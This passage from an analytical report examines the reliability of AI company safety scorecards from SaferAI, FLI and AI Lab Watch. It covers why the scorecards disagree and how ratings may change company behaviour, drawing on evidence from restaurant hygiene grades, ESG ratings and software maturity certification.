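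A score was much steadier. When Naik and colleagues left unrated capabilities out of the average, an agent's score changed by only 1.7 points out of 100 between dossiers, and the agents stayed in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.92). This is the most direct evidence so far on how the two formats behave with the same raters and material, and it favours the average for repeatability. But that steadiness depends on leaving out blanks, which assumes that an agent does about as well on the capabilities nobody could assess as on the rest. When the lowest-coverage agents instead got zero for their blanks, as the published scores require, the correlation fell to 0.66.

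The 12 agents without a definite level show the same problem. The releases contained everything the models needed for the 22 missing gate ratings. For three of those ratings, the missing information was in a later part of the introductory file, which the program had cut off at 6,000 characters.

The team also varied the scheme's settings at random 2,000 times. Changing the weights, the credit for different kinds of evidence and the width of a stripe never changed the final level of more than one agent. When the team varied the gates as well, ten levels typically changed. The safety gate requires an "adequate" rating on up to six capabilities, and lowering this to "basic" would have changed 13 of the 30 levels.

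A gate is only as reliable as the requirement behind it. Three of the gate capabilities had an alpha below 0.667, a common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions:

- **Whether others can run the agent: 0.50.** This was a prevalence effect. Of 80 ratings, 74 were the same and none was low enough to fail the gate, so the low alpha did no harm.
- **Whether it keeps untrusted text apart from its instructions: 0.37.** Here the models really disagreed about which agents fell short.
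- **Whether it reports its own failures: 0.22.** The models disagreed even more about this one.

The models' ratings agreed far more closely on whether an agent isolates the code it runs and whether it asks for approval before consequential actions. Naik and colleagues now propose to judge gates by how well raters agree on the pass-or-fail decision, because that decision sets the level. Designers of a tier for AI companies could test possible gates the same way before choosing them. Raters would probably agree on whether a company "publishes a whistleblowing policy", but probably not on whether it "has a strong safety culture".

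There are two reasons not to carry the numbers over directly. All the models came from one family, so they may share misreadings that would not show up as disagreement between them. Also, no human rated the same agents for comparison.

The problem with evidence does carry over, but SaferAI is fairly safe from it because its raters read each framework in full, and anyone repeating the work would read the same pages. FLI is more exposed because its staff choose what goes into the grading sheets, and every reviewer sees the same sheets. Even if the reviewers agreed perfectly, a different research team might have found another lawsuit or left out a favourable paper, which could have changed the grades.

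### Why scorecards disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind

Scorecards differ in what they set out to rate as well as in who does the rating. Investors have the same difficulty with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance record, known as ESG ratings. In *Aggregate Confusion*, published in 2022, the economists Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six agencies that produce them. The correlation between any two agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. They sorted the agencies' indicators into shared categories and divided the disagreement into three parts:

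- **Measurement, 56%.** Agencies assess the same subject differently. One might judge working conditions by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits.
- **Scope, 38%.** One agency covers a subject, such as lobbying, that another leaves out.
- **Weight, 6%.** Agencies disagree about how much each subject should count.

They also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall view of a company seems to influence its scores for particular subjects.

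Three scorecards from 2025 rated the same five AI companies:

| Company | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch, July | FLI, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 27% | 2.64 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 17% | 2.10 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 1.76 |
| Meta | 21% | 5% | 1.06 |
| xAI | 16% | 3% | 1.23 |

All three scorecards rank the five companies in the same order in seven of the ten possible pairs. Random rankings would match in two or three pairs on average. Anthropic ranks first on every scorecard, and OpenAI always ranks above Meta and xAI. The order varies for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google DeepMind and Meta, and Meta and xAI. The ratings are not entirely independent, since FLI gave its reviewers SaferAI's scores in 2025 and all three raters read many of the same documents.

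Raters disagree most clearly about Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) both published ratings on 17 July 2025. SaferAI rated Meta higher, Semafor reported, while FLI rated Google DeepMind higher by 0.70 points, or about two steps on its letter-grade scale. Stein-Perlman also rated Google DeepMind higher that month, by 16 percentage points.

Differences in weighting explain little of this disagreement. Google DeepMind was ahead of Meta in all seven of AI Lab Watch's categories, so no set of weights could have put Meta ahead. In SaferAI's ratings, doubling the weight of risk treatment would put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta, but its lead would be only 7 points even if risk treatment were the only category counted.

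Differences in the scorecards' scope explain much more of the disagreement. Google DeepMind leads Meta by 16 points on AI Lab Watch, and 7.6 of those points come from risk assessment, where Google DeepMind scored 29% and Meta 1%. Another 3.9 points come from help for safety research, which has no counterpart among SaferAI's domains. Google DeepMind told TIME that SaferAI's ratings did not account for all of the company's safety efforts.

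SaferAI's earlier ratings support this explanation. In October 2024, when SaferAI still considered research papers and other public documents, it gave Google DeepMind about twice Meta's score, according to Semafor. MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) gives Meta's earlier score as 14%. That would put Google DeepMind at about 28%, a lead of roughly 14 points, close to the 16 that AI Lab Watch found using a broad range of evidence. However, the evidence SaferAI considered was not the only thing that changed between its two editions. Meta also published its safety framework, which would have narrowed the gap anyway.

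SaferAI's way of scoring probably also helps explain why Meta ranks one point above Google DeepMind. SaferAI marks companies down for optional wording, which Google DeepMind's framework uses often, and gives Meta 41% for describing how its models could lead to harm, the highest score of the twelve companies. A rater who cared less about the difference between "may" and "will" could easily have reversed the order. The gap comes entirely from governance, where a single researcher gave the initial scores and Meta has 15% to Google DeepMind's 11%. Their scores in the other three domains add up to the same total.

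The Future of Life Institute's 2026 grades come closest to isolating differences in how raters judge the same indicators. For its safety frameworks domain, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, but had its own panel assign the grades. The panel gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−, the reverse of SaferAI's 2025 order, which suggests that raters can rank companies differently even when they look for the same things. However, the panel was not grading the documents that SaferAI scored in 2025. Google DeepMind had since extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and models used only inside the company, and Meta had added detail to its own. The reviewers also chose their own weights.

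Stelling and colleagues argue that the different assessments complement each other because they measure different parts of safety practice. This is right when the assessments differ in scope. A reader can accept both that Meta's framework makes slightly firmer promises and that Google DeepMind does far more safety work. But the argument doesn't explain why two raters would apply the same indicators to the same text and reach opposite conclusions. In that case, at least one of them has made a mistake or the indicator is too vague.

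Nobody has measured how much each source of disagreement contributes to the differences between AI scorecards, as Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon did for ESG ratings. With only a few companies and scorecards, such a breakdown would be fragile. Differences in scope may well account for more than the 38% they found, since ESG agencies at least try to rate roughly the same thing. The rater effect could also matter. An FLI reviewer who admires Anthropic's openness might judge its risk assessments more generously, and averaging the panel's scores would not remove that bias if most reviewers shared it.

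### From "moderate" to "weak"

SaferAI's ratings of Anthropic are hard to compare across editions because SaferAI changed almost every part of its method between them. In October 2024 Chow reported a score of 2.2 out of 5, which SaferAI labelled "moderate". In July 2025 MLex reported a score of 35%, which SaferAI labelled "weak". Semafor described the later ratings as "the same analysis" despite the changes in method.

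| | October 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0 to 5 | 0% to 100% |
| Domains | Three, without governance | Four, including governance |
| Evidence | All public documents | Safety frameworks only |
| Anthropic | 2.2, "moderate" | 35%, "weak" |
| Meta | "Very weak", later given as 14% | 22% |

The old scale ran from 0 for no risk management to 5 for strong risk management. Dividing an old score by five puts it on the same range as the new percentages, but the criteria differ, so 44% on the old criteria and 44% on the new ones would not describe equally good practices. Anthropic's 2.2 was equivalent to 44%, so its score seems to have fallen by nine points. Meta's 14% would be 0.7 out of 5, which suggests that SaferAI also converted its old scores by dividing by five.

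Adding a governance domain in 2025 made Anthropic's decline look smaller, because governance is Anthropic's best domain. In the later version published in SaferAI's paper, Anthropic scores 34% overall but averages 29% across the other three domains. On roughly the subjects that SaferAI covered in 2024, Anthropic's score therefore fell by about 15 points, not nine. SaferAI had left governance out at first partly because it affects all the other domains, so scoring it separately might count the same strengths twice.

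The fall in Anthropic's score between the 2024 and 2025 ratings has at least three possible causes. The new indicators may be stricter. The narrower evidence probably hurts a company that publishes a lot of research. Anthropic's policy had also changed. The 2024 rating did not take account of the update Anthropic published that October, while the 2025 rating covers a later version. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' revisions had weakened their commitments, so part of the fall could be real, but the two published scores aren't enough to determine how much.

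SaferAI could change Anthropic's label from "moderate" to "weak" by moving the boundary between the two, even if Anthropic's practices had not got worse. A reader who saw only the labels would assume that they had, and that Anthropic had fallen to the level of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2024, when both were already rated "weak".

Some conclusions hold under both methods. Anthropic scored highest in both editions, despite different indicators and evidence, which makes its first place more credible than either edition could alone. It is still one rater's view, and OpenAI came within two points in 2025. xAI's change is also easier to interpret because it followed the publication of a new framework. xAI scored 0 out of 5 in 2024 because it had published almost nothing about risk management, and 16% in SaferAI's later paper, though the size of the increase depends on the method.

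For the other companies, SaferAI could separate the causes by scoring the documents that were public in October 2024 with the 2025 checklist. Scoring only the old frameworks and comparing them with the new ones would show how much the companies' commitments had changed. Adding the old research papers and model reports would then show how much the narrower evidence had lowered each company's score. When statistical agencies change how they calculate inflation, they similarly publish the old and new series side by side for a while. Without such a comparison, any chart that joins the two editions will still have a break between 2024 and 2025.

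## How ratings change what companies do

A company that knows how it is rated can look for the easiest way to improve its rating. The easiest way depends on the rating format, even if the indicators are the same.

### What one improvement earns

Suppose a scorecard has 65 equally weighted indicators. A company that raises one of them from 0 to 50% adds about 0.8 points (50/65) to its percentage score, whatever its other scores are. The same improvement raises its maturity tier only if it meets the last requirement the company was missing for the next tier. It raises a letter grade only if the company was already close to the next grade.

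SaferAI's actual weights make the rewards very uneven:

| Indicator raised from 0 to 50% | Share of the total | Points gained |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining which risks the framework leaves out | 5% | 2.5 |
| An indicator of average weight | 1.5% | 0.8 |
| Promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | 0.19% | 0.1 |

A company that cared only about its percentage would choose the improvements with the highest value of *w* × Δ*s* / *c*, where *w* is an indicator's weight, Δ*s* is the rise in its score and *c* is the cost. The formula leaves out how much an improvement reduces risk. The company would probably start with wording, since changing "we may" to "we will" costs almost nothing at the time of publication. Writing a page about excluded risks is also far cheaper than improving protection against theft.

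A tiered rating gives a company the most reason to improve when it is just below a threshold. Suppose the next level is worth $10 million to a company and each missing requirement would cost $2 million to meet. A company missing one requirement would gain a net $8 million by meeting it. A company missing six would have to spend $12 million to gain $10 million, so the rating gives it no reason to meet even one. A company that has already reached the level gains nothing by exceeding it and can save money by letting its practices slip to the minimum.

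Letter grades have more boundaries, so the gaps between them are smaller. If every reviewer on FLI's panel raised a company by one step in one domain, its overall score would usually rise by 0.3/6, or 0.05. In July 2026, one such rise would have taken Anthropic from a C+ to a B−. Google DeepMind would have needed six such rises to reach a C+, but a one-step fall in one domain would have dropped it below a C. The letter grade therefore gave Google DeepMind much more reason to avoid a decline than to improve.

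These predictions assume that a company cares a lot about its rating and little about anything else. Researchers have tested similar predictions in industries that have had public ratings for longer.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a card to display after each hygiene inspection. A score of 90 to 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. Restaurants that scored below 70 got a card showing their numerical score. The county had inspected restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could now see the result.

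Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared inspections and sales at 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. They used differences in when restaurants received their first hygiene grade cards and when cities made displaying them compulsory. After allowing for changes in the scoring rules, they found that compulsory display raised scores by an average of 4.4 points, or 5.3%. Where display was voluntary, scores rose by 3.25 points.

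Restaurants also had a financial reason to care about their grades. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not vary with its hygiene score. Compulsory cards raised revenue by 5.7% for restaurants with an A and 0.7% for those with a B, and lowered it by about 1% for those with a C. With average revenue of about $260,000 a year, moving from 89 points (a B) to 90 (an A) was worth roughly $13,000 a year, while a further point left the grade on the card unchanged.

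Higher scores could mean cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors. To tell these apart, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions for foodborne illness and found a 20% fall. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2018) report that this result came up in 61% of the debates they identified around the world about adopting restaurant grades.

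Ho and colleagues reproduced the original calculation, then extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state in the years before the cards arrived, and illness fell sharply across the region in 1998. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to nearby counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same "effect", so the fall in illness is not good evidence that the cards worked. They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. But without the hospital result, lenient inspectors could account for some of the rise in scores.

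There is strong evidence of leniency in later years. *Mandatory Disclosure, Letter-Grade Systems, and Corruption* (Makofske, 2017) analysed 140,163 inspections in the county from October 2014 to September 2016. The most common score was exactly 90, the lowest A. That alone doesn't prove manipulation, because a restaurant might do only enough to earn an A.

Makofske tested this using eleven types of violation for which the county's inspectors could deduct either two or four points, depending on severity. The test compared restaurants whose letter grade depended on this choice with slightly cleaner restaurants whose grade did not. The restaurants whose grade was at stake were 28% to 40% more likely to receive the smaller deduction, even though the cleaner restaurants should have received it more often. The pattern held for all eleven violations, including poor hand washing, which a restaurant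 can easily avoid. Makofske estimates that inspectors may have improved the letter in about 27% of the inspections where they had the chance, or 4.2% of all inspections.

In 2017 the county added a three-point penalty for restaurants with more than one four-point violation. In some inspections, the choice between deducting two and four points now decided the letter grade when it previously had not. *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?* (Makofske, 2025) found that inspectors became 46% more likely to choose the smaller deduction in those cases. The inspectors who responded most to the letter grade seemed to be generally stricter than their colleagues, so replacing careless inspectors would not have solved the problem.

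An assessor who assigns maturity tiers is in a similar position when one attribute falls just short of a boundary. FLI's reviewers have less opportunity to do this because they grade separately and a company's overall letter depends on an average they don't control. SaferAI's raters have no boundary to aim for, but they can see which company a decision would put first.

### Pollution and charitable giving

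Companies' responses to ratings of their social and environmental record vary more. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, expected poor ratings to have the largest effect, especially on firms that could improve cheaply. They tested this on ratings that guide investors towards environmentally responsible companies and found that firms with poor initial ratings later improved more than others.

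Amanda Sharkey and Patricia Bromley reached a slightly different conclusion, described in Chicago Booth's *One Way to Tame Polluters*. They tracked toxic emissions from companies that the rating agency KLD added to its list between 2001 and 2004, and from companies it left unrated. Being rated prompted companies to cut emissions, whatever rating they received. Both results are encouraging for raters of AI companies. The emissions data measure an outcome directly, but nobody has a comparable yearly figure for the risk an AI company creates.

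A threshold had the opposite effect on charitable giving. In the early 1990s, KLD began to label large American companies as generous if they gave at least 1.5% of their pre-tax profits to charity. Its founders hoped the others would give more. Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos found that the labeled companies instead cut their giving by about a quarter, from above 2% of profits to about 1.5% (*Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022). The companies below the threshold did not respond. The gap between the two groups had lasted for many years before the label existed, so the fall was probably not a natural return to the average.

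Under a tiered rating, we would expect some companies to drift down to a threshold while the rest ignore it, but Lewis and Carlos suspect a different cause for this pattern. Investors at the time wanted companies to maximise profit, and managers may have worried that a reputation for generosity would make them look wasteful. An AI company could have a similar worry if its investors took a high safety grade as a sign that it was moving too slowly.

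A rater's praise can also fail to predict a company's conduct. KLD listed environmental "strengths" and "concerns" for each company. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found in *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* that companies with more concerns later had slightly more pollution and more regulatory violations. The strengths did not accurately predict either. If the same is true of AI companies, a rater's list of failings would be a better guide to their conduct than its list of good practices. A company may have adopted some of those practices because they are visible and cheap.

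Leslie drew a similar lesson from his restaurant study, warning in a Stanford GSB article (2005) that health insurers graded on a report card might change their behaviour to get the best grade, even if the criteria were wrong for them.

### Contractors and maturity levels

Software contractors had a stronger incentive to improve their ratings than any AI company has now, because winning a contract could depend on their maturity level. In 2002 the US Defense Department required the equivalent of Capability Maturity Model (CMM) level 3 for major systems such as weapons. Bidders without it had to submit a plan for reducing the risk, according to Route Fifty's *Feds must weigh worth of vendors' CMM claims* (2002).

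Some contractors tried to get a maturity level without adopting the practices it required. CIO's *Bursting CMM Hype* describes an assessor who met an executive hoping to buy a level 2 rating so that his company could bid for defence work, though she could tell from early discussions that it was at level 1. The same article reports that some outsourcing firms exaggerated or lied about their levels. Buyers could not easily check these claims because, as Route Fifty's *Maintain control* (2002) points out, independent assessors, rather than the Software Engineering Institute, conferred the levels.

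By 2007 the Defense Department had no policy requiring a particular CMMI level, but many of its programmes still asked bidders for one. Defense AT&L's *Improving the Integrity of the CMMI Product Suite* (2007) reports that some suppliers did not behave consistently with the levels they had attained, and that there were problems with the integrity of assessments. The department now requires some contractors to have a cybersecurity maturity level, and assessment is again a weak point. Shaw's *DoD Audit Flags Weaknesses in Cybersecurity Certification Vetting, Heightening Compliance Risks* describes a 2025 audit that found critical weaknesses in how the department authorises the organisations that carry out the assessments.

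This evidence doesn't show how often companies cheated, and the earlier finding that mature processes were associated with fewer software defects suggests that many companies really did improve. But if governments one day require AI companies to reach a safety tier, someone will have to check the assessors, and more carefully the more that tier is worth to the companies.

### Whether scorecards have changed AI companies

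There is very little direct evidence that scorecards have changed what AI companies do. No company appears to have publicly credited one with a change to its safety practices. The clearest claim of an effect comes from a rater, FLI's Max Tegmark, who told Axios that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He also pointed out that more than half of the companies now answer it, after showing little or no interest at first.

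FLI counts survey participation as one of its indicators, so a company can raise its grade a little by replying, without making its models safer.

Companies' safety frameworks have become fuller while outsiders have been rating them. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or expanded their frameworks before the latest edition of its ratings, but it also notes that legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were approaching. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria resemble some provisions of the EU Code of Practice. A company that improved on one of SaferAI's indicators may therefore have been preparing for regulation.

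xAI moved in the other direction. In August 2025, a month after SaferAI's ratings had marked companies down for optional wording, xAI replaced its February draft with a framework that contained more of it:

- **Outside testing:** The draft committed xAI to having an external team test its safeguards. The final version says only that xAI "may" give outside teams or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications.
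- **Law enforcement:** The draft promised to notify the authorities immediately in an emergency. The final version says that xAI "may notify" them.

Both changes lowered xAI's scores. The low rating did not stop xAI from weakening its promises, but one case can't show that ratings have no effect. xAI might have weakened them further if nobody had been rating it.

Researchers could better test whether ratings cause companies to change by comparing different parts of the same framework. SaferAI publishes a suggested improvement beside each score. If companies' next revisions followed these suggestions more often than equally easy ones that SaferAI had kept private, the rating would be the likely reason. A weaker test could use only the indicators that no law covers, where legal deadlines could not explain improvements.

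### The retreat from promises to pause

The promise to stop development if a model becomes too dangerous is probably the most important in any framework and the hardest to keep. The top four companies in FLI's index have all weakened it while being regularly rated in public, and FLI reports that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

Anthropic has explained its change in the most detail. Earlier versions of its policy implied that it would pause whenever it could not keep the risk from its models acceptable. Version 3.0, from February 2026, divides the old commitments in two. Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections against the misuse of models for chemical and biological weapons, whatever other companies do. It recommends that the whole industry adopt more demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop a well-resourced state from stealing a model, but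 says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem, in which each company would be worse off acting alone even if all would benefit from acting together. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges in the policy that this has not yet happened.

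Anthropic still commits to delaying development in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. The second is when there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk of catastrophe. If a rival adopts a better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic promises a "significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

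Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report a further reason. Under the old policy, if Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a threshold, it would have had to adopt very costly protections or even pause, so it had an incentive not to declare this. The restaurant inspectors faced a similar choice when two points decided a letter. A threshold can distort the judgement of the people who decide whether something has crossed it, and at Anthropic those people worked for the company that would bear the cost.

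Williams and Freund, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and earlier versions of the policy had let the company lower its protections if competitors did not have similar ones. They think it is better to be honest about such limits than to keep a promise the company would not follow. They also value the addition of regular reports on the overall risk from Anthropic's models and a public list of safety goals. But they argue that deploying a dangerous model in breach of a promise would have caused a scandal, while publishing a report in which the company admits the danger and justifies deployment will cause a much smaller one. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

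It is hard to tell whether others have done so. Meta's promise, for example, was already conditional in 2025. The four companies may have influenced one another or all responded to the same competition.

Ratings could hardly have prevented the change. The effect of a similar promise on OpenAI's score suggests that the indicator on halting development makes up about 3% of SaferAI's total. Anthropic scored 50% on it in 2025, so removing the promise completely would lower its total by about 1.6 points. Anthropic would lose first place to OpenAI, but it would lose far more by stopping work on a new model while competitors continued. FLI's panel criticised the change, but Anthropic's grade for its framework rose.

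### Firm promises and legal fines

Scorecards and the law create opposite incentives for how companies word their safety frameworks. SaferAI gives more credit for "we will" than for "we may", but California can fine a company under SB 53 for breaking its own framework, so "we may" carries less legal risk.

Suppose a company sees a 20% chance that it will break a promise, and a 50% chance that the state would then impose the maximum fine of $1 million. Making the promise firm would have an expected cost of 0.2 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $100,000. In return, the company might gain about 0.4 points on its SaferAI score. A company that spends billions of dollars on computing can easily afford $100,000, but its lawyers may worry more about repeated fines, bad publicity and uncertainty about what counts as a violation.

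Some of the ways a company can reduce the conflict do little for safety. It can make firm promises only about what it already intends to do, which raises its score without changing its conduct. It can also withdraw a promise before breaking it, since the law lets companies revise their frameworks if they publish a justification.

A company can also keep separate documents. In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework that covers the requirements of laws such as SB 53, separate from its better-known policy. SaferAI rated the policy because it was more comprehensive. A reader could therefore give Anthropic credit for an ambitious promise in the policy, while the promises a regulator is most likely to enforce are in the framework.

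On 24 of SaferAI's 65 indicators, the highest score went to a company outside the five that led in model capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders could learn from those companies' provisions. They also raise the possibility that companies with weaker models can publish ambitious commitments because they face less pressure to carry them out.

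SaferAI addresses vague wording by rewarding outside auditing on some indicators. If an auditor checks what a company does, the public has less need to rely on what the company says it "will" do. Auditing would also lower the reward for promises that a company writes down but doesn't carry out.

### Conflicts of interest

SaferAI discloses in two footnotes that it helped write G42's framework. Readers can therefore allow for this involvement, but they can't tell from the disclosure how much to adjust the score. G42 leads fourth-placed Meta by three points. If familiarity led the raters to score G42's text three points too high on average, that would account for the entire lead.

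The high score can be explained without favouritism, because a company that takes advice from the designers of a checklist will naturally produce a document that fits it. G42 got 90% for its management risk committee, when ten of the other eleven companies got 0%, and 90% for its commitment to yearly outside audits. G42 is the best-documented case of a rater influencing a framework, although the influence came through direct advice and not through a published score. SaferAI could settle the doubt about its ranking by asking another organisation to score G42 with the same checklist.

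Assessors face a more familiar conflict of interest when the company they assess pays them, as a contractor seeking a CMM level might. The Los Angeles inspectors worked for the county and still favoured restaurants near a grade boundary, so independence from the company is not always enough. It may help more if scorers can't see how each decision affects the final rating. A rater could have one person score the indicators, without company names where possible, and another combine the scores.

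### Companies that refuse or object

A company can also respond to a rating by refusing to cooperate with the rater. xAI stopped answering FLI's survey in 2026 and fell from fourth place to seventh in the same edition. Participation is one of ten indicators in one of six domains, so if reviewers weighted indicators and domains equally, the refusal could directly account for at most about 0.07 of the 0.52 points that xAI lost. xAI may also have stopped answering because it expected a bad grade and saw no point in helping.

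Economists have a theory of why such refusals should be rare. The best company discloses its quality to stand out from the rest. The next best then has to disclose as well, or customers will assume it is among the worst, and so on down to the last company. The restaurants with voluntary cards improved almost as much as those with compulsory ones, which fits the theory, although Jin and Leslie caution that the restaurants may have expected display to become compulsory soon. The theory also depends on customers noticing when a company doesn't disclose and thinking less of it, and xAI's customers may not know that the survey exists.

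SaferAI avoids this problem because it needs only a published document. Companies can still object that the document is the wrong thing to judge, as Google DeepMind did when it complained that SaferAI's ratings left out some of its safety work.

Mistral, which came last in FLI's index, told Axios that the index penalises its practice of releasing models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify. It believes that the businesses using a model should build in the safety controls they need. It also sees models that outsiders can inspect as a check on the power of a few companies that make such decisions "behind closed doors".

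This is a reasonable complaint about some indicators. For example, FLI rates whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which a company that releases its weights can hardly do. Whether that should count against the company depends on how dangerous the model is. But open weights don't prevent Mistral from publishing a safety framework, which it pledged to do in 2024, or from answering a survey about how its staff can report concerns.
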